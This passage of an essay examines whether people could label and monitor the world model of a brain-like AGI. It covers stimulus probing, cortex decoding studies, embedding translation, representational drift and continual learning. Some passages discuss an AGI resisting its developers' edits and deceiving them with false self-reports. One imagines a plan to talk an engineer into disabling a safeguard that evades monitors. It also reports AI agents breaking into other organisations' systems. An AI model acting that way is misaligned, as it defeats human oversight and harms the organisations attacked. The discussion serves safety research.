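One of Byrnes's readers proposed fixing part of the world model's format in advance, so that the AGI had to represent the world as objects in three-dimensional space. Programmers could then refer to a solar panel directly and ask how much power it would produce in standard sunlight, instead of training a predictor that might fail in unfamiliar situations. But the reader accepted that people might not be able to define honesty precisely, and Byrnes doubts that much of what people care about can be described as objects in space.

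Cyc, a database of everyday knowledge, is the extreme case of naming by hand. People defined its concepts and wrote rules about how they relate. Byrnes says it has hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts. Each is easy to find and name because a person entered it under that name. But Byrnes calls writing an AGI's entire world model this way hopelessly impractical, and several hundred thousand concepts would be only a few per cent of the ten million in his example.

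Byrnes thinks Cyc could help people read a model that learns for itself, and he would like someone to buy it and make it freely available. Its concepts could replace the dictionary words in his Thought Assessor scheme, which would give the programmers a much longer list of labels. People could also try to match Cyc's concepts to parts of the AGI's world model. He expects the match to be fuzzy at best, with one concept often corresponding to several on the other side and some to none. Cyc would also lack any ideas that the AGI had worked out and people had not, and those are among the ones the AGI's developers would most need to understand.

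## Can names be found after learning?

Matching Cyc's concepts to a finished world model would mean adding names after the AGI had learned. People could do this from outside by presenting something they can already name and seeing which units respond, or by comparing the relations among the unnamed concepts with those in a model that has names. Researchers have tried both on existing systems, including the human cortex, whose world model is also unlabelled.

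### Playing the phrase "human flourishing"

Byrnes would start by presenting stimuli. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* describes what he would try if someone published an algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow. He calls it the least bad plan he knows of, and says he can't tell whether it would lead to a good future. The plan goes roughly as follows.

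1. Developers train the AGI until it has learned a lot of human language. By then it will have some concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to understand people who use the phrase.
2. They let it watch YouTube videos and record which units become active when someone says "human flourishing".
3. They study those units further, checking when else they are active and what they connect to.
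4. They edit the part of the AGI that assigns value to its thoughts, so that any thought involving those units gets a very high value. The values of everything else could drop to zero or fade gradually.
5. They let the AGI act.

Byrnes compares the result to a person who abruptly falls in love with the moon. She would gaze at it more, perhaps collect moon-themed cards, and strongly oppose anyone who planned to blow it up, though nobody had told her to. The developers would have to make their edit after the AGI had formed the concept but before it became willing and able to resist them. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between the two.

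One objection is that the units might stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing", or for a person saying them in a YouTube video. An AGI that valued people saying the phrase might fill the world with people repeating it. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, and his answer is the third step, the extra work of confirming what the units represent before anyone edits anything. He adds that the AGI must understand that the real world is real and YouTube videos are not. It might need some training in a robot body to learn this, which could put its developers at a disadvantage against competitors.

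A few well-chosen clips could help confirm what a unit represents. The table shows when the unit would be active under three possible explanations.

| Clip | Human flourishing | The phrase, spoken or written | A person saying the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor says "human flourishing" | Active | Active | Active |
| The phrase appears on a silent screen | Active | Active | Inactive |
| An actor says "human resources" | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
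| A silent film shows a healthy, contented town | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The second and fourth clips can distinguish between the three explanations, but the first can't. A unit that passed every test might still represent prosperity, or scenes that people tend to approve of, instead of flourishing. More clips could rule out those explanations too, if somebody thought to test for them. The clips would also have to cover cases where people disagree about what flourishing is. Byrnes describes the concept as a loose bundle of associations, and concedes that an AGI built this way might stop people from changing themselves into something that no longer fit the concept well.

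He chose "human flourishing" partly because people talk about it and films depict it, so an AGI can learn the concept by watching. A concept such as "I am being sincerely helpful" has the first-person problem described earlier, since developers can't tell from the AGI's behaviour when it is sincere.

### Reading the cortex with a scanner

Neuroscientists already use stimuli to label parts of the human cortex, but with much poorer access than an AGI's developers would have. An fMRI scanner measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) used voxels 2.6 millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. It took four steps to produce semantic maps, which show the kinds of meaning each voxel responds to.

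1. Four people each listened to ten hours of stories in the scanner.
2. The researchers described every word in the stories with 985 numbers, which record how often it appears near each of 985 reference words in a large collection of text.
3. For each voxel, they fitted a set of weights that predicts its activity from those numbers.
4. They used the weights to predict how strongly the voxel would respond to each of 10,470 words. The words with the highest predictions serve as its label.

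The last step lets a voxel's label include words the person never heard in the scanner. On the resulting maps, concrete concepts lie near the areas for vision and touch. Other regions respond to social concepts, violence or mental states.

A model of this kind can also start from a name and predict where to look. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* describes one that takes any written sentence and predicts the brain activity of a person looking at a picture with that caption. The model's predictions for a few sentences about people, places and food reproduced known differences in brain activity. A programmer with a similar tool could type a description of Alzheimer's disease and get a list of units to check first.

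Other researchers work in the opposite direction, from brain activity to text. In *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025), six people each spent about 17 hours watching or recalling short silent videos. Online workers had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model had converted the captions into lists of numbers. Horikawa trained a simple linear model to predict those numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, a program started with a meaningless placeholder, repeatedly changed words, and kept the versions whose numbers best matched those predicted from brain activity.

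The finished description identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. Accuracy was almost as high when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas. When participants closed their eyes and recalled a video, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them. All participants had just read a prompt telling them which video to recall. The prompt probably doesn't explain the result, because descriptions based on brain activity during reading were less accurate.

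Horikawa's descriptions also include who did what to whom, which Byrnes's 30,000 word assessors would miss. When he shuffled a description's words, it fitted the brain activity less well and distinguished less clearly between videos. However, the videos showed ordinary scenes from the web. Horikawa acknowledges that his method might favour typical arrangements, and that nobody has tested it on unusual ones such as a man biting a dog. A monitor for an AGI would need to describe unusual cases correctly.

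The words in these descriptions come from the people who wrote the captions. Horikawa told them to describe what was visible, so the descriptions rarely mention emotions. When he trained the system on captions with shuffled words, it produced incoherent text. He therefore calls his method an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind. *Brain-CLIPLM* takes a similar view of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. It treats the task as recovering a few key ideas from the brain, which a language model then uses to write a sentence.

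In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined recordings from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words in three languages. Their system could recognise some words absent from its training data, and its performance kept rising as they added recordings.

These results rule out the strong reading of the opacity claim for the cortex, because people have correctly read some of what it has learned. But picking one video out of 100 is far easier than picking one concept out of ten million, and every experiment used content that somebody had already put into words.

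### From one person to another

Labelling would take much less work if the labels for one system could be carried over to the next. Tang and Huth tested this by treating three of their participants as references and the fourth as new. They mapped the references using five hours of stories, then had the new person listen to 24 minutes of the same stories. From this they learned which combinations of the references' voxels predicted each of the new person's voxels.

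To check the transferred map, they compared it with one based on five hours of the new person's own data. For each voxel, they took the 20 words with the highest predicted responses on each map. More than 10% of the words were the same, or about two in 20, compared with 0.19% by chance. Even two good labels for a voxel could share few words, because many of the 10,470 words have similar meanings. On a looser measure, which compared the rankings of all the words, the transferred map also did better than one made from the same 24 minutes of the new person's data alone. The transferred maps remained better even with more than three hours of data from the new person.

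Aligning people's brain activity also worked with twenty minutes of silent film, so it doesn't require them to understand language. *Through their eyes* reports that a decoder trained on one person could reconstruct what others were seeing once their brain activity had been aligned using 952 images that everyone had viewed. Decoders transfer less well between kinds of input. According to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, a decoder trained on pictures always does worse on language than one trained on language, and vice versa.

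This suggests that AGI developers could label a second system with a small fraction of the work it took to label the first. But the human participants all had the same kind of brain and similar lives, and a new AGI design might differ from the last one more than people differ from each other. The transfer also requires both systems to experience the same stories, films or pictures.

### Matching concepts by their distances

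The other general method needs no shared stimuli. It relies on the fact that a world model treats some concepts as more alike than others. Suppose researchers have a named model that contains four concepts, with these distances between them:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Tyre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| **Wolf** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| **Cat** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Tyre** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

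They also have an unlabelled model with four numbered nodes:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Node 1** | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| **Node 2** | 10 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| **Node 3** | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| **Node 4** | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Node 2 is far from everything else, so it must be the tyre. Node 4 is at a distance of 8 from the tyre, which makes it the dog. Node 3, at 9, is the wolf, and node 1, at 10, is the cat. The three remaining distances confirm the match. There are 24 ways to pair four names with four nodes, and only this one fits.

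As noted earlier, nobody could name Byrnes's ten million nodes from the numbers alone. But a reader who also has a second model with named nodes can sometimes work out the names, because renumbering the nodes doesn't change the distances between them.

The match depends on the distances being similar in both models and distinctive for each node. If the wolf and cat nodes were the same distance from dogs and the same distance from tyres, nobody could tell which was which. A node with no counterpart in the named model would get no name, or a wrong one. With ten million nodes, researchers couldn't try every possible pairing, so they would need a faster way to find a good one.

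### Translating between text models

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) presents such a method for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models use to represent the meaning of a passage. Different models produce incompatible embeddings. The researchers collected embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another, then trained a translator, called vec2vec, to convert between them. The training used no pairs of embeddings known to come from the same text.

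The training had three requirements. Translated embeddings had to pass as real with a second network being trained to detect fakes. Translating an embedding to the other model and back had to return roughly the original. And the relations between pairs of passages had to stay the same after translation, as in the example with four nodes. Removing this last requirement reduced accuracy for one pair of models from 91% to zero.

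To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's embedding and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the other model belonged to the same passage. Five models gave 20 pairings of source and target, and the closest embedding was the right one 82 to 100% of the time, depending on the pairing. Some of those models were similar enough to match without a translator, but the translator also worked between models built on different base networks, where comparing embeddings directly failed completely.

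They also used the translator to find out what unknown embeddings were about. They translated embeddings of medical records and compared them with the known model's embeddings of disease descriptions. A correct description was among the ten closest for 9 to 90% of the records, depending on the pair of models. The concept "alveolar periostitis" was preserved in translation even though it never appeared in the translator's training data. This is close to what Byrnes's programmer needs, because the method names unlabelled content without running the model that produced it.

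The method was much less reliable outside the conditions it was trained for. When the base networks differed, it matched 1 to 60% of the medical records to the right embedding. Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, succeeded between 0 and 72% of the time. In one test, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model were enough to reach 81% accuracy, but with 10,000 accuracy fell to 1%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and used the best result.

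All the models in the main tests had learned from human writing. A cortex-like model that learned mostly from cameras and a robot body would probably be harder to match with a text model, and the results with CLIP suggest this too. Vec2vec translates the representation of a whole passage, but it doesn't identify which units in the unknown model carry a particular concept.

### How much structure do different models share?

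Whether matching could work for an AGI depends on how similar the internal relations of different systems are. The best-known optimistic view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because they are modelling the same world.

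Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from the way researchers measured similarity. Wider networks score higher on several common measures even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks give 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 scores can be large by chance.

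Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the data, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data, most of the trend towards convergence disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were.

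You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this comparison mixes up two questions, whether the similarity is local or global and whether it concerns relations or exact distances. To separate them, they used the shortest set of links that connects every item. In the example with four concepts, those links are dog–wolf, dog–cat and dog–tyre. The researchers checked how many links two models had in common, and then how much the agreement fell when the lengths also had to match. Each shared link counted for

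weight = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ sets how strict the test is. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for a half when τ is 1 and for practically nothing when τ is 0.01.

More capable models generally shared more links, both those between close neighbours and those that span the whole collection. As the test required link lengths to match more closely, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. You and colleagues find more convergence than Gröger and colleagues do, but both teams conclude that models match much better on which things are related than on exact distances.

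That makes matching harder than the four-node example suggests. If researchers knew the links but not their lengths, they could identify the dog, because it is the only concept linked to all the others, but they could not tell the wolf, the cat and the tyre apart. Showing the system pictures of a tyre and a cat would let them identify those two concepts, and then the wolf by elimination. In a large model, developers could similarly use stimuli to name some concepts with confidence, then use those to work out their neighbours.

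Programmers who study stripped software, which has lost its original variable names, use a variable's role to guess its name. A variable that starts at zero, goes up by one each time and stops at the length of a list is almost certainly a counter. Software tools can make similar guesses after training on programs whose names are intact, because programmers reuse the same patterns. But if a variable holds a quantity nobody has used before, the tool has no earlier examples to learn from, so Byrnes's nonsense variable names would be hardest to replace for such quantities.

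### Would an AGI's concepts be like ours?

Both methods work best if an AGI divides up the world roughly as people do. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information relevant elsewhere and drops the rest. For example, someone planning a road needs to know there is a wood on the hill, but not where every leaf is. According to the hypothesis, the world largely determines which summaries are efficient, so different minds should arrive at many of the same ones.

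*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* builds an optimistic case on this hypothesis. It also argues that an AGI's world model should store all its concepts in a consistent format, because many parts of the AGI, including its planner, would need access to any of them. People who worked out the format could then interpret the whole model at once instead of one feature at a time.

The argument about format is weaker than it looks, because Byrnes's ten million nodes have a perfectly consistent format but no names. Finding names for them would depend on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that most of the nodes have counterparts in human thought.

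The essay also gives evidence against its own view. Researchers used a technique called ROME to edit a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about the tower, the model answered as if it were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. This suggests that the model didn't store all its information about Rome in one place. The essay suggests that a unified world model may become useful only in more capable systems, or that researchers may not yet have recognised the one that is there. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

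Even good abstractions can conflict. In the essay's example, people can be grouped by nationality, profession or political movement, and each grouping is useful but can't be recovered from the others. One commenter argued that, depending on its training, an AGI might therefore have several concepts that roughly match one human concept and none that match another. Someone looking for "human values" in its world model could find three candidates and have no way to tell which one people meant.

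The most important objection, from another commenter, is that the hypothesis covers only some of an AGI's concepts. For it to cover a concept, a natural abstraction has to exist, the AGI has to learn it accurately, and people have to be able to understand it. The commenter thought all three conditions were reasonably likely to hold for things like trees and dogs. A third commenter was very optimistic about finding a concept such as "chair" but very pessimistic about "human values". The essay replies that human values may well be muddled, but that other targets, such as doing what a person means, should be more concrete.

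The evidence from existing models fits this division. Systems that learn from the same world and a lot of human data learn similar relationships between ordinary things. None of the studies above tested concepts that people don't have, and it's hard to see how they could have, since all their pictures and text came from people.

### Entries that defy description

Byrnes's first objection to relying on interpretability was that some entries, such as the charismatic salesperson's rules of thumb, may be impossible to describe. Neither method handles these well, because no recording contains someone saying the name of such a rule, and no labelled model has a counterpart to match it with.

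But researchers can label a unit without defining what it represents. Suppose a unit in the salesperson's world model becomes active when a customer says "I'll think about it" while still holding the product, and makes her stop talking and wait. Researchers could collect the situations that activate the unit, observe what it does and call it the "waiting rule". They could then test the label by predicting when the unit will respond in new conversations. If the predictions are right, the label is reliable, even though nobody could have written the rule in a sales manual. People learn the names of colours and smells from examples in a similar way.

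This answer works only if people can see what the examples have in common. A rule might depend on 40 small cues in a customer's voice and posture that form no pattern a person could recognise. Researchers could still record when the unit was active, but calling it "rule 6,113" wouldn't help anyone predict what it would do next. A second network trained on the recordings might predict this, but people wouldn't understand that network either.

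Developers could also ask a brain-like AGI that had learned to speak what it thought a unit represented. Its answer would be a useful hypothesis, which they could test with new stimuli or by changing the unit's activity. Reports can also help check other methods. Horikawa's participants rated how well various captions matched what they had seen, and his decoded descriptions were closer to the captions they rated highly. But a report that agrees with a label doesn't establish that the label is correct, because people may invent a plausible reason for something they did automatically. A report also can't show that nothing is missing. A system with a reason to deceive its developers could give false reports, and its reports would be least trustworthy about the concepts that matter most for safety.

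How much the indescribable entries matter depends on what developers want to do. To give an AGI a goal, they need to find only the concepts in that goal, which will be concepts people already have. The objection from indescribable entries is therefore weak for this purpose, and the main difficulty is with familiar but vague concepts such as flourishing.

The objection is stronger when developers want to monitor an AGI's plans. A plan to talk an engineer into disabling a safeguard could consist almost entirely of unnamed rules about how to influence people. Developers might still catch it by labelling the outcome, such as "the engineer now believes something false", because people have words for that even if they have none for the technique. They would miss it if the AGI also represented the outcome using concepts that people lack, or if it followed rules that had worked before without ever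 representing the engineer's false belief.

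## Does continual learning make a cortex-like model harder to read?

Whatever method people use to name a unit, they only know the name is right at the time they test it. In a deployed transformer the name can stay right, because developers usually freeze the weights before release. All the copies run the same network, so what researchers learn about a feature in one copy holds for the others. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. To teach the model something lasting, its developers have to retrain it on both the old material and the new, which is slow and expensive.

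A brain-like AGI would keep learning while it worked, which is the clearest way in which it would be harder to read than a transformer. A label could become wrong after someone had checked it, and copies that started out identical would eventually need separate labels.

### Five edits a second

In the 2026 exchange about ten million unlabelled nodes, Byrnes guessed that a person edits their world model about five times a second, as often as they consult it. He presumed that an AGI working at human speed would do the same.

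An AGI that made five edits a second around the clock would make 432,000 edits a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 7,200 hours, or 900 people working eight-hour shifts. Byrnes also imagines a careless competitor running 100,000 AGIs. At the same rate, these would make 43.2 billion edits a day, which would take 90 million people to review.

The rate is an assumption that nobody has measured. It also isn't clear what counts as one edit. In a graph it might be a change to a single link, but in a brain or a neural network one experience can slightly change many connections at once. But the conclusion would change only if the assumed rate were far too high. At one edit every ten seconds, each AGI would still need 18 full-time reviewers.

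### Which edits would need review?

Reviewing every edit would make little sense, however, because a unit's label becomes wrong only when the unit's role changes, as when the pattern for dogs begins to respond to sheep. Most of what a person learns in a day is like learning where she left her keys, which doesn't change what her concept of keys stands for.

Suppose developers care about 1,000 of the ten million nodes, such as those for deception, death and the AGI's own goals. On Byrnes's figures, each node has about 200 links, counting both directions, so these nodes have about 200,000 of the billion links. If each edit changed one link at random, about 86 of the day's edits would change one of these 200,000 links. One person could review those edits in an hour and a half.

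An AGI that spent the day on Alzheimer's disease would mostly revise what it knew about Alzheimer's disease, so real edits wouldn't be random. If edits were a hundred times as common among the watched nodes, reviewing them would take 18 people. A company could afford that for one valuable system, but 100,000 copies that each learned different things would need 1.8 million reviewers.

Watching a fixed set of nodes would also miss new concepts. Byrnes expects an AGI to invent some, and compares reading its thoughts to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a list of the connections in his brain. One reader replied that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem doesn't understand his chess either and only needs predictions about things it does understand, and that the same could be true of an AGI's developers. The reader is right that nobody has to follow every thought, but the developers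 would then depend on the predictors staying accurate as the AGI's thoughts change.

Developers could therefore test the labels and ignore the individual edits. They could copy the AGI every night and test the copy while the original kept running. Showing 20 one-second clips for each of 1,000 named concepts would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. By the time the results arrived, the original would have made another 100,000 edits. Whether that matters depends on how quickly labels go out of date, and recordings from living brains give some idea of this.

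### Neurons that change their meaning

Representational drift is a gradual change in what neurons respond to while the animal's task and behaviour stay the same. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, studied it in five mice that ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start showed which way to turn for a reward. After the mice had learned the task almost perfectly, the researchers followed the same neurons for about a month in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps link what an animal sees with what it does. When they suppressed activity there in other mice, the share of correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance.

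On a typical day, 29% of the active neurons carried information about which kind of trial the mouse was on. Among neurons that the researchers could identify on at least 15 days, only about 2% carried this information on every one of those days. Most of the changes were gains or losses of a preference for one kind of trial, and fewer than 5% of neurons switched their preference from one kind to the other. A label such as "left turn" would therefore usually stop applying rather than come to mean "right turn". That is safer than a reversed label, but a monitor that relies on a "deception" unit will still miss deception if the unit stops responding to it.

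Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed these recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. Of the neurons strongly tuned to a place in the maze, 60% had changed their tuning after two weeks and 80% over 30 days. The researchers also trained decoders to estimate the mouse's position from a weighted sum of neural activity, the same kind of calculation that Byrnes's "dog" assessor uses. Within a single day, the average error was 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. A decoder trained on one day's data did worse on other days, and the error grew with the gap between them. If a cortex-like AGI's neural tuning drifted like this, a frozen Thought Assessor would become less accurate in the same way.

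Drift was more severe in the mouse's olfactory cortex, which processes smells. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, and only 2.8% kept the same responses to a set of odours. A program trained on the first day's recordings to identify odours from activity just after a sniff was right 74% of the time that day and 33% of the time on the last day. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

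The researchers measured drift as the angle between patterns of activity, where 0 degrees means the same pattern and 90 means no resemblance. The patterns drifted by an average of 1.3 degrees a day. In another experiment, the patterns for odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, and those for unfamiliar odours by 0.9. Once the daily exposure stopped, the patterns for the familiar odours drifted as fast as the others.

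Importance did not have this protective effect. The researchers paired one odour with an electric shock, and its pattern drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours, even though the mice kept fleeing from it. If an AGI worked the same way, the label for its concept of a rare kind of catastrophe could stop matching sooner than the label for its concept of a keyboard, however much the developers cared about the catastrophe. The developers would have to schedule their tests by how rarely the AGI used a concept as well as by how much the concept mattered.

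Other recordings show much less change. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over months in the olfactory bulb, which supplies the olfactory cortex, so the cortex can drift while its inputs stay fairly stable. In the visual cortex, according to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably. *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* found that some neurons kept their tuning to struggling and freezing over several days in threatened mice.

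Some apparent drift may also come from changes in the animal's behavior. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* reports that individual neurons were stable and attributes most of the fluctuation to unrestricted movements. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some of the drift to changes in how animals take in the same scene. Developers could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving a copy of an AGI exactly the same input on two different days.

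### What stays the same while neurons drift

Mice keep solving the maze, so something in the brain must keep up with the changes or be unaffected by them. Driscoll and colleagues found that the whole population of neurons carried stable information about the task for over a week, even as individual neurons changed. Rule and colleagues fitted a single decoder to recordings from several days. It did slightly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately, but much better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random. Adjusting its weights by about 12 to 25% per session was enough to match the daily decoders.

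A simple learning rule, like the one for the "dog" assessor, could make these adjustments, but it has to be given the right answer each time. Developers can keep supplying labelled clips for dogs, whereas they would face the first-person problem again for the AGI's own sincerity.

Drift can also leave the relations between concepts intact. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier findings that drift within a cortical region is consistent with an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection of the whole set of activity patterns. The made-up example below has two units and three concepts, and negative numbers mean less activity than usual.

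| | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| **Wolf** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Tyre** | 5 | −10 | 10 | −5 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 responds most to dogs and wolves. Afterwards it responds most to tyres, so the label "dog-like animals" would now be wrong. But the rotation leaves the distances unchanged, with dog and wolf 5 apart, dog and tyre 11.2, and wolf and tyre 15.8. Developers who had labelled the earlier version could therefore recover the labels by matching distances, as in the example with four numbered nodes. The match should be easier here than between two separately trained models, because the labelled version is the same system from a day or a week earlier.

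In the olfactory cortex, however, Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between odours changed too, and training their program on several days of recordings did not help. They suggest that the cause may be the olfactory cortex's unstructured wiring, and that other unstructured parts of the cortex may behave similarly. The more reassuring results come from tasks that depend on a few variables, such as position, speed and which way to turn, so they don't show that a population of neurons carrying millions of concepts would preserve the distances among all of them.

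### Would an AGI drift?

Neuroscientists don't know why neurons drift, and the reason determines whether engineers would have to copy the drift. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists several proposals. Drift may be a fault that the brain has to compensate for, it may help an animal keep learning, or it may mark when a memory formed. An AGI needn't drift if the cause is a fault of living tissue, since a number stored in a computer doesn't change until a program changes it. But if drift is part of how the cortex learns new things without losing old ones, an AGI that copied the cortex's methods would probably drift too.

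The evidence is mixed. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, neural representations drifted no more in mice that performed a task every day for a week than in mice that had the week off, which suggests that the passage of time matters more than practice. But the mice that had the week off were still awake and learning other things. Daily exposure slowed drift in the olfactory cortex, whereas *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites studies of the hippocampus in which experience increased drift.

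Human concept cells give more hope that a label given to a cell will stay accurate. Niediek and colleagues reported example cells that still responded to the same picture after almost 24 hours. The electrodes don't stay in for long, so nobody knows whether the cells keep responding to the same concepts for years.

But concept cells can acquire new meanings within hours. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which patients learned to associate two unrelated things. In about half the cases, the concept cell responded to the new item as quickly as to the original one. That suggests the cell's tuning had changed, since it would have responded later if the new item had merely reminded the patient of the original. A cell labeled as responding to a friend might therefore come to respond also to the café where the patient met her, which would make the label incomplete.

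Such additions at least tend to make sense, because the different people or places a cell responds to are usually related. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found this in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* by comparing cells' responses with patients' own ratings and a measure based on the web. Developers who rechecked a unit could therefore start with concepts close to its old name.

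People can also keep reading a changing cortex for a long time if they have a good way to check the result. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes an implant that was still decoding speech and cursor movements accurately more than 19 months after surgery. This doesn't show that the neurons kept the same tuning, because engineers can recalibrate such a decoder. Recalibration works well here because the user knows which word he or she meant, but few of an AGI's concepts would have a known correct answer to check against.

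### Features that survive further training

Transformers also change when their developers train them further. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activity using a dictionary of features, still works after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Autoencoders trained on the earlier versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model could reconstruct most of the later versions' activity well, but the one for Gemma 2B could not. The researchers also adapted the old Mistral autoencoder to the chatbot using far less data than they needed to train a new one.

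This suggests that developers wouldn't have to start again after every update, and the same may hold for a cortex-like model. But the test measured reconstruction, and autoencoders can reconstruct activity well without finding a model's real features. A feature's name could also become wrong even if its direction didn't change. And chatbot training is short compared with the training that precedes it, while an AGI might learn on the job for years and form concepts missing from the old dictionary.

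### Language models that learn during use

Researchers are trying to give language models continual learning, which makes brain-like AGI harder to read. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and train on it. The model could then answer 47% of questions about such passages without rereading them, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. However, it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned later ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is the main obstacle to updating a network bit by bit.

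*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, describes a method that reduces forgetting by limiting which parts of the model can change. The model has a large bank of memory slots, and learning alters only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when the researchers retrained all the weights.

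The method was designed to protect old knowledge, but it would also help people keep labels correct. Developers would have a list of the slots that had changed and could recheck only those, though an unchanged slot might still play a new role if other parts of the model began to use it differently. Engineers could build something similar into a cortex-like AGI.

More ambitious systems are still plans. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a page by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and stays coherent. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but the page presents this as his view, not as a result demonstrated at that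 scale.

If companies deploy transformers that learn in this way, those models will lose the advantage of fixed weights. A label checked in one copy might be wrong in another, and developers would face the same choice between testing repeatedly and trusting old labels. Conversely, developers could freeze a brain-like AGI before deploying it, and one analysis would serve all its copies. Byrnes doubts this would help much, because he thinks an AGI would have to keep learning to do anything as demanding as building a company over several years. He is probably right about projects of that length, but for shorter jobs the copies could work from fixed weights while developers prepared and tested the next version.

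### Would a firm that inspects its AGI fall behind?

Byrnes's final objection is that even a workable method of inspection may be too slow for competing firms to keep using. A firm that halted its AGI for inspection for an hour a day would lose about 4% of its working time, while one that followed each month of work with a month of analysis would lose half. Byrnes expects each inspection to be a large research project, which is closer to the second case. Testing copies would let the AGI keep working, but a cautious firm would still have to wait for the results before allowing any risky action or sharing what one copy had learned with the others.

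Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a change in the direction Byrnes would expect. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause at OpenAI in September, after its agents had probed US government websites.

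These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they are weak evidence about routine inspection. They came after the two companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, when both companies had strong reasons to be seen to act. The pauses lasted for weeks, and the two companies' August pauses came close together, so neither company gave its main rival a long head start. The companies paused to improve security and control, which doesn't require anyone to read a world model.

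A firm that regularly inspected its brain-like AGI would have to pay for the checks and interrupt a system that was earning money, even when nothing had gone wrong. Its competitors could keep their systems running, since no incident would be forcing them to stop. Requiring every firm to run the same checks would remove much of this disadvantage, but only if the checks were quick enough to repeat and regulators could tell whether a firm had done them properly.
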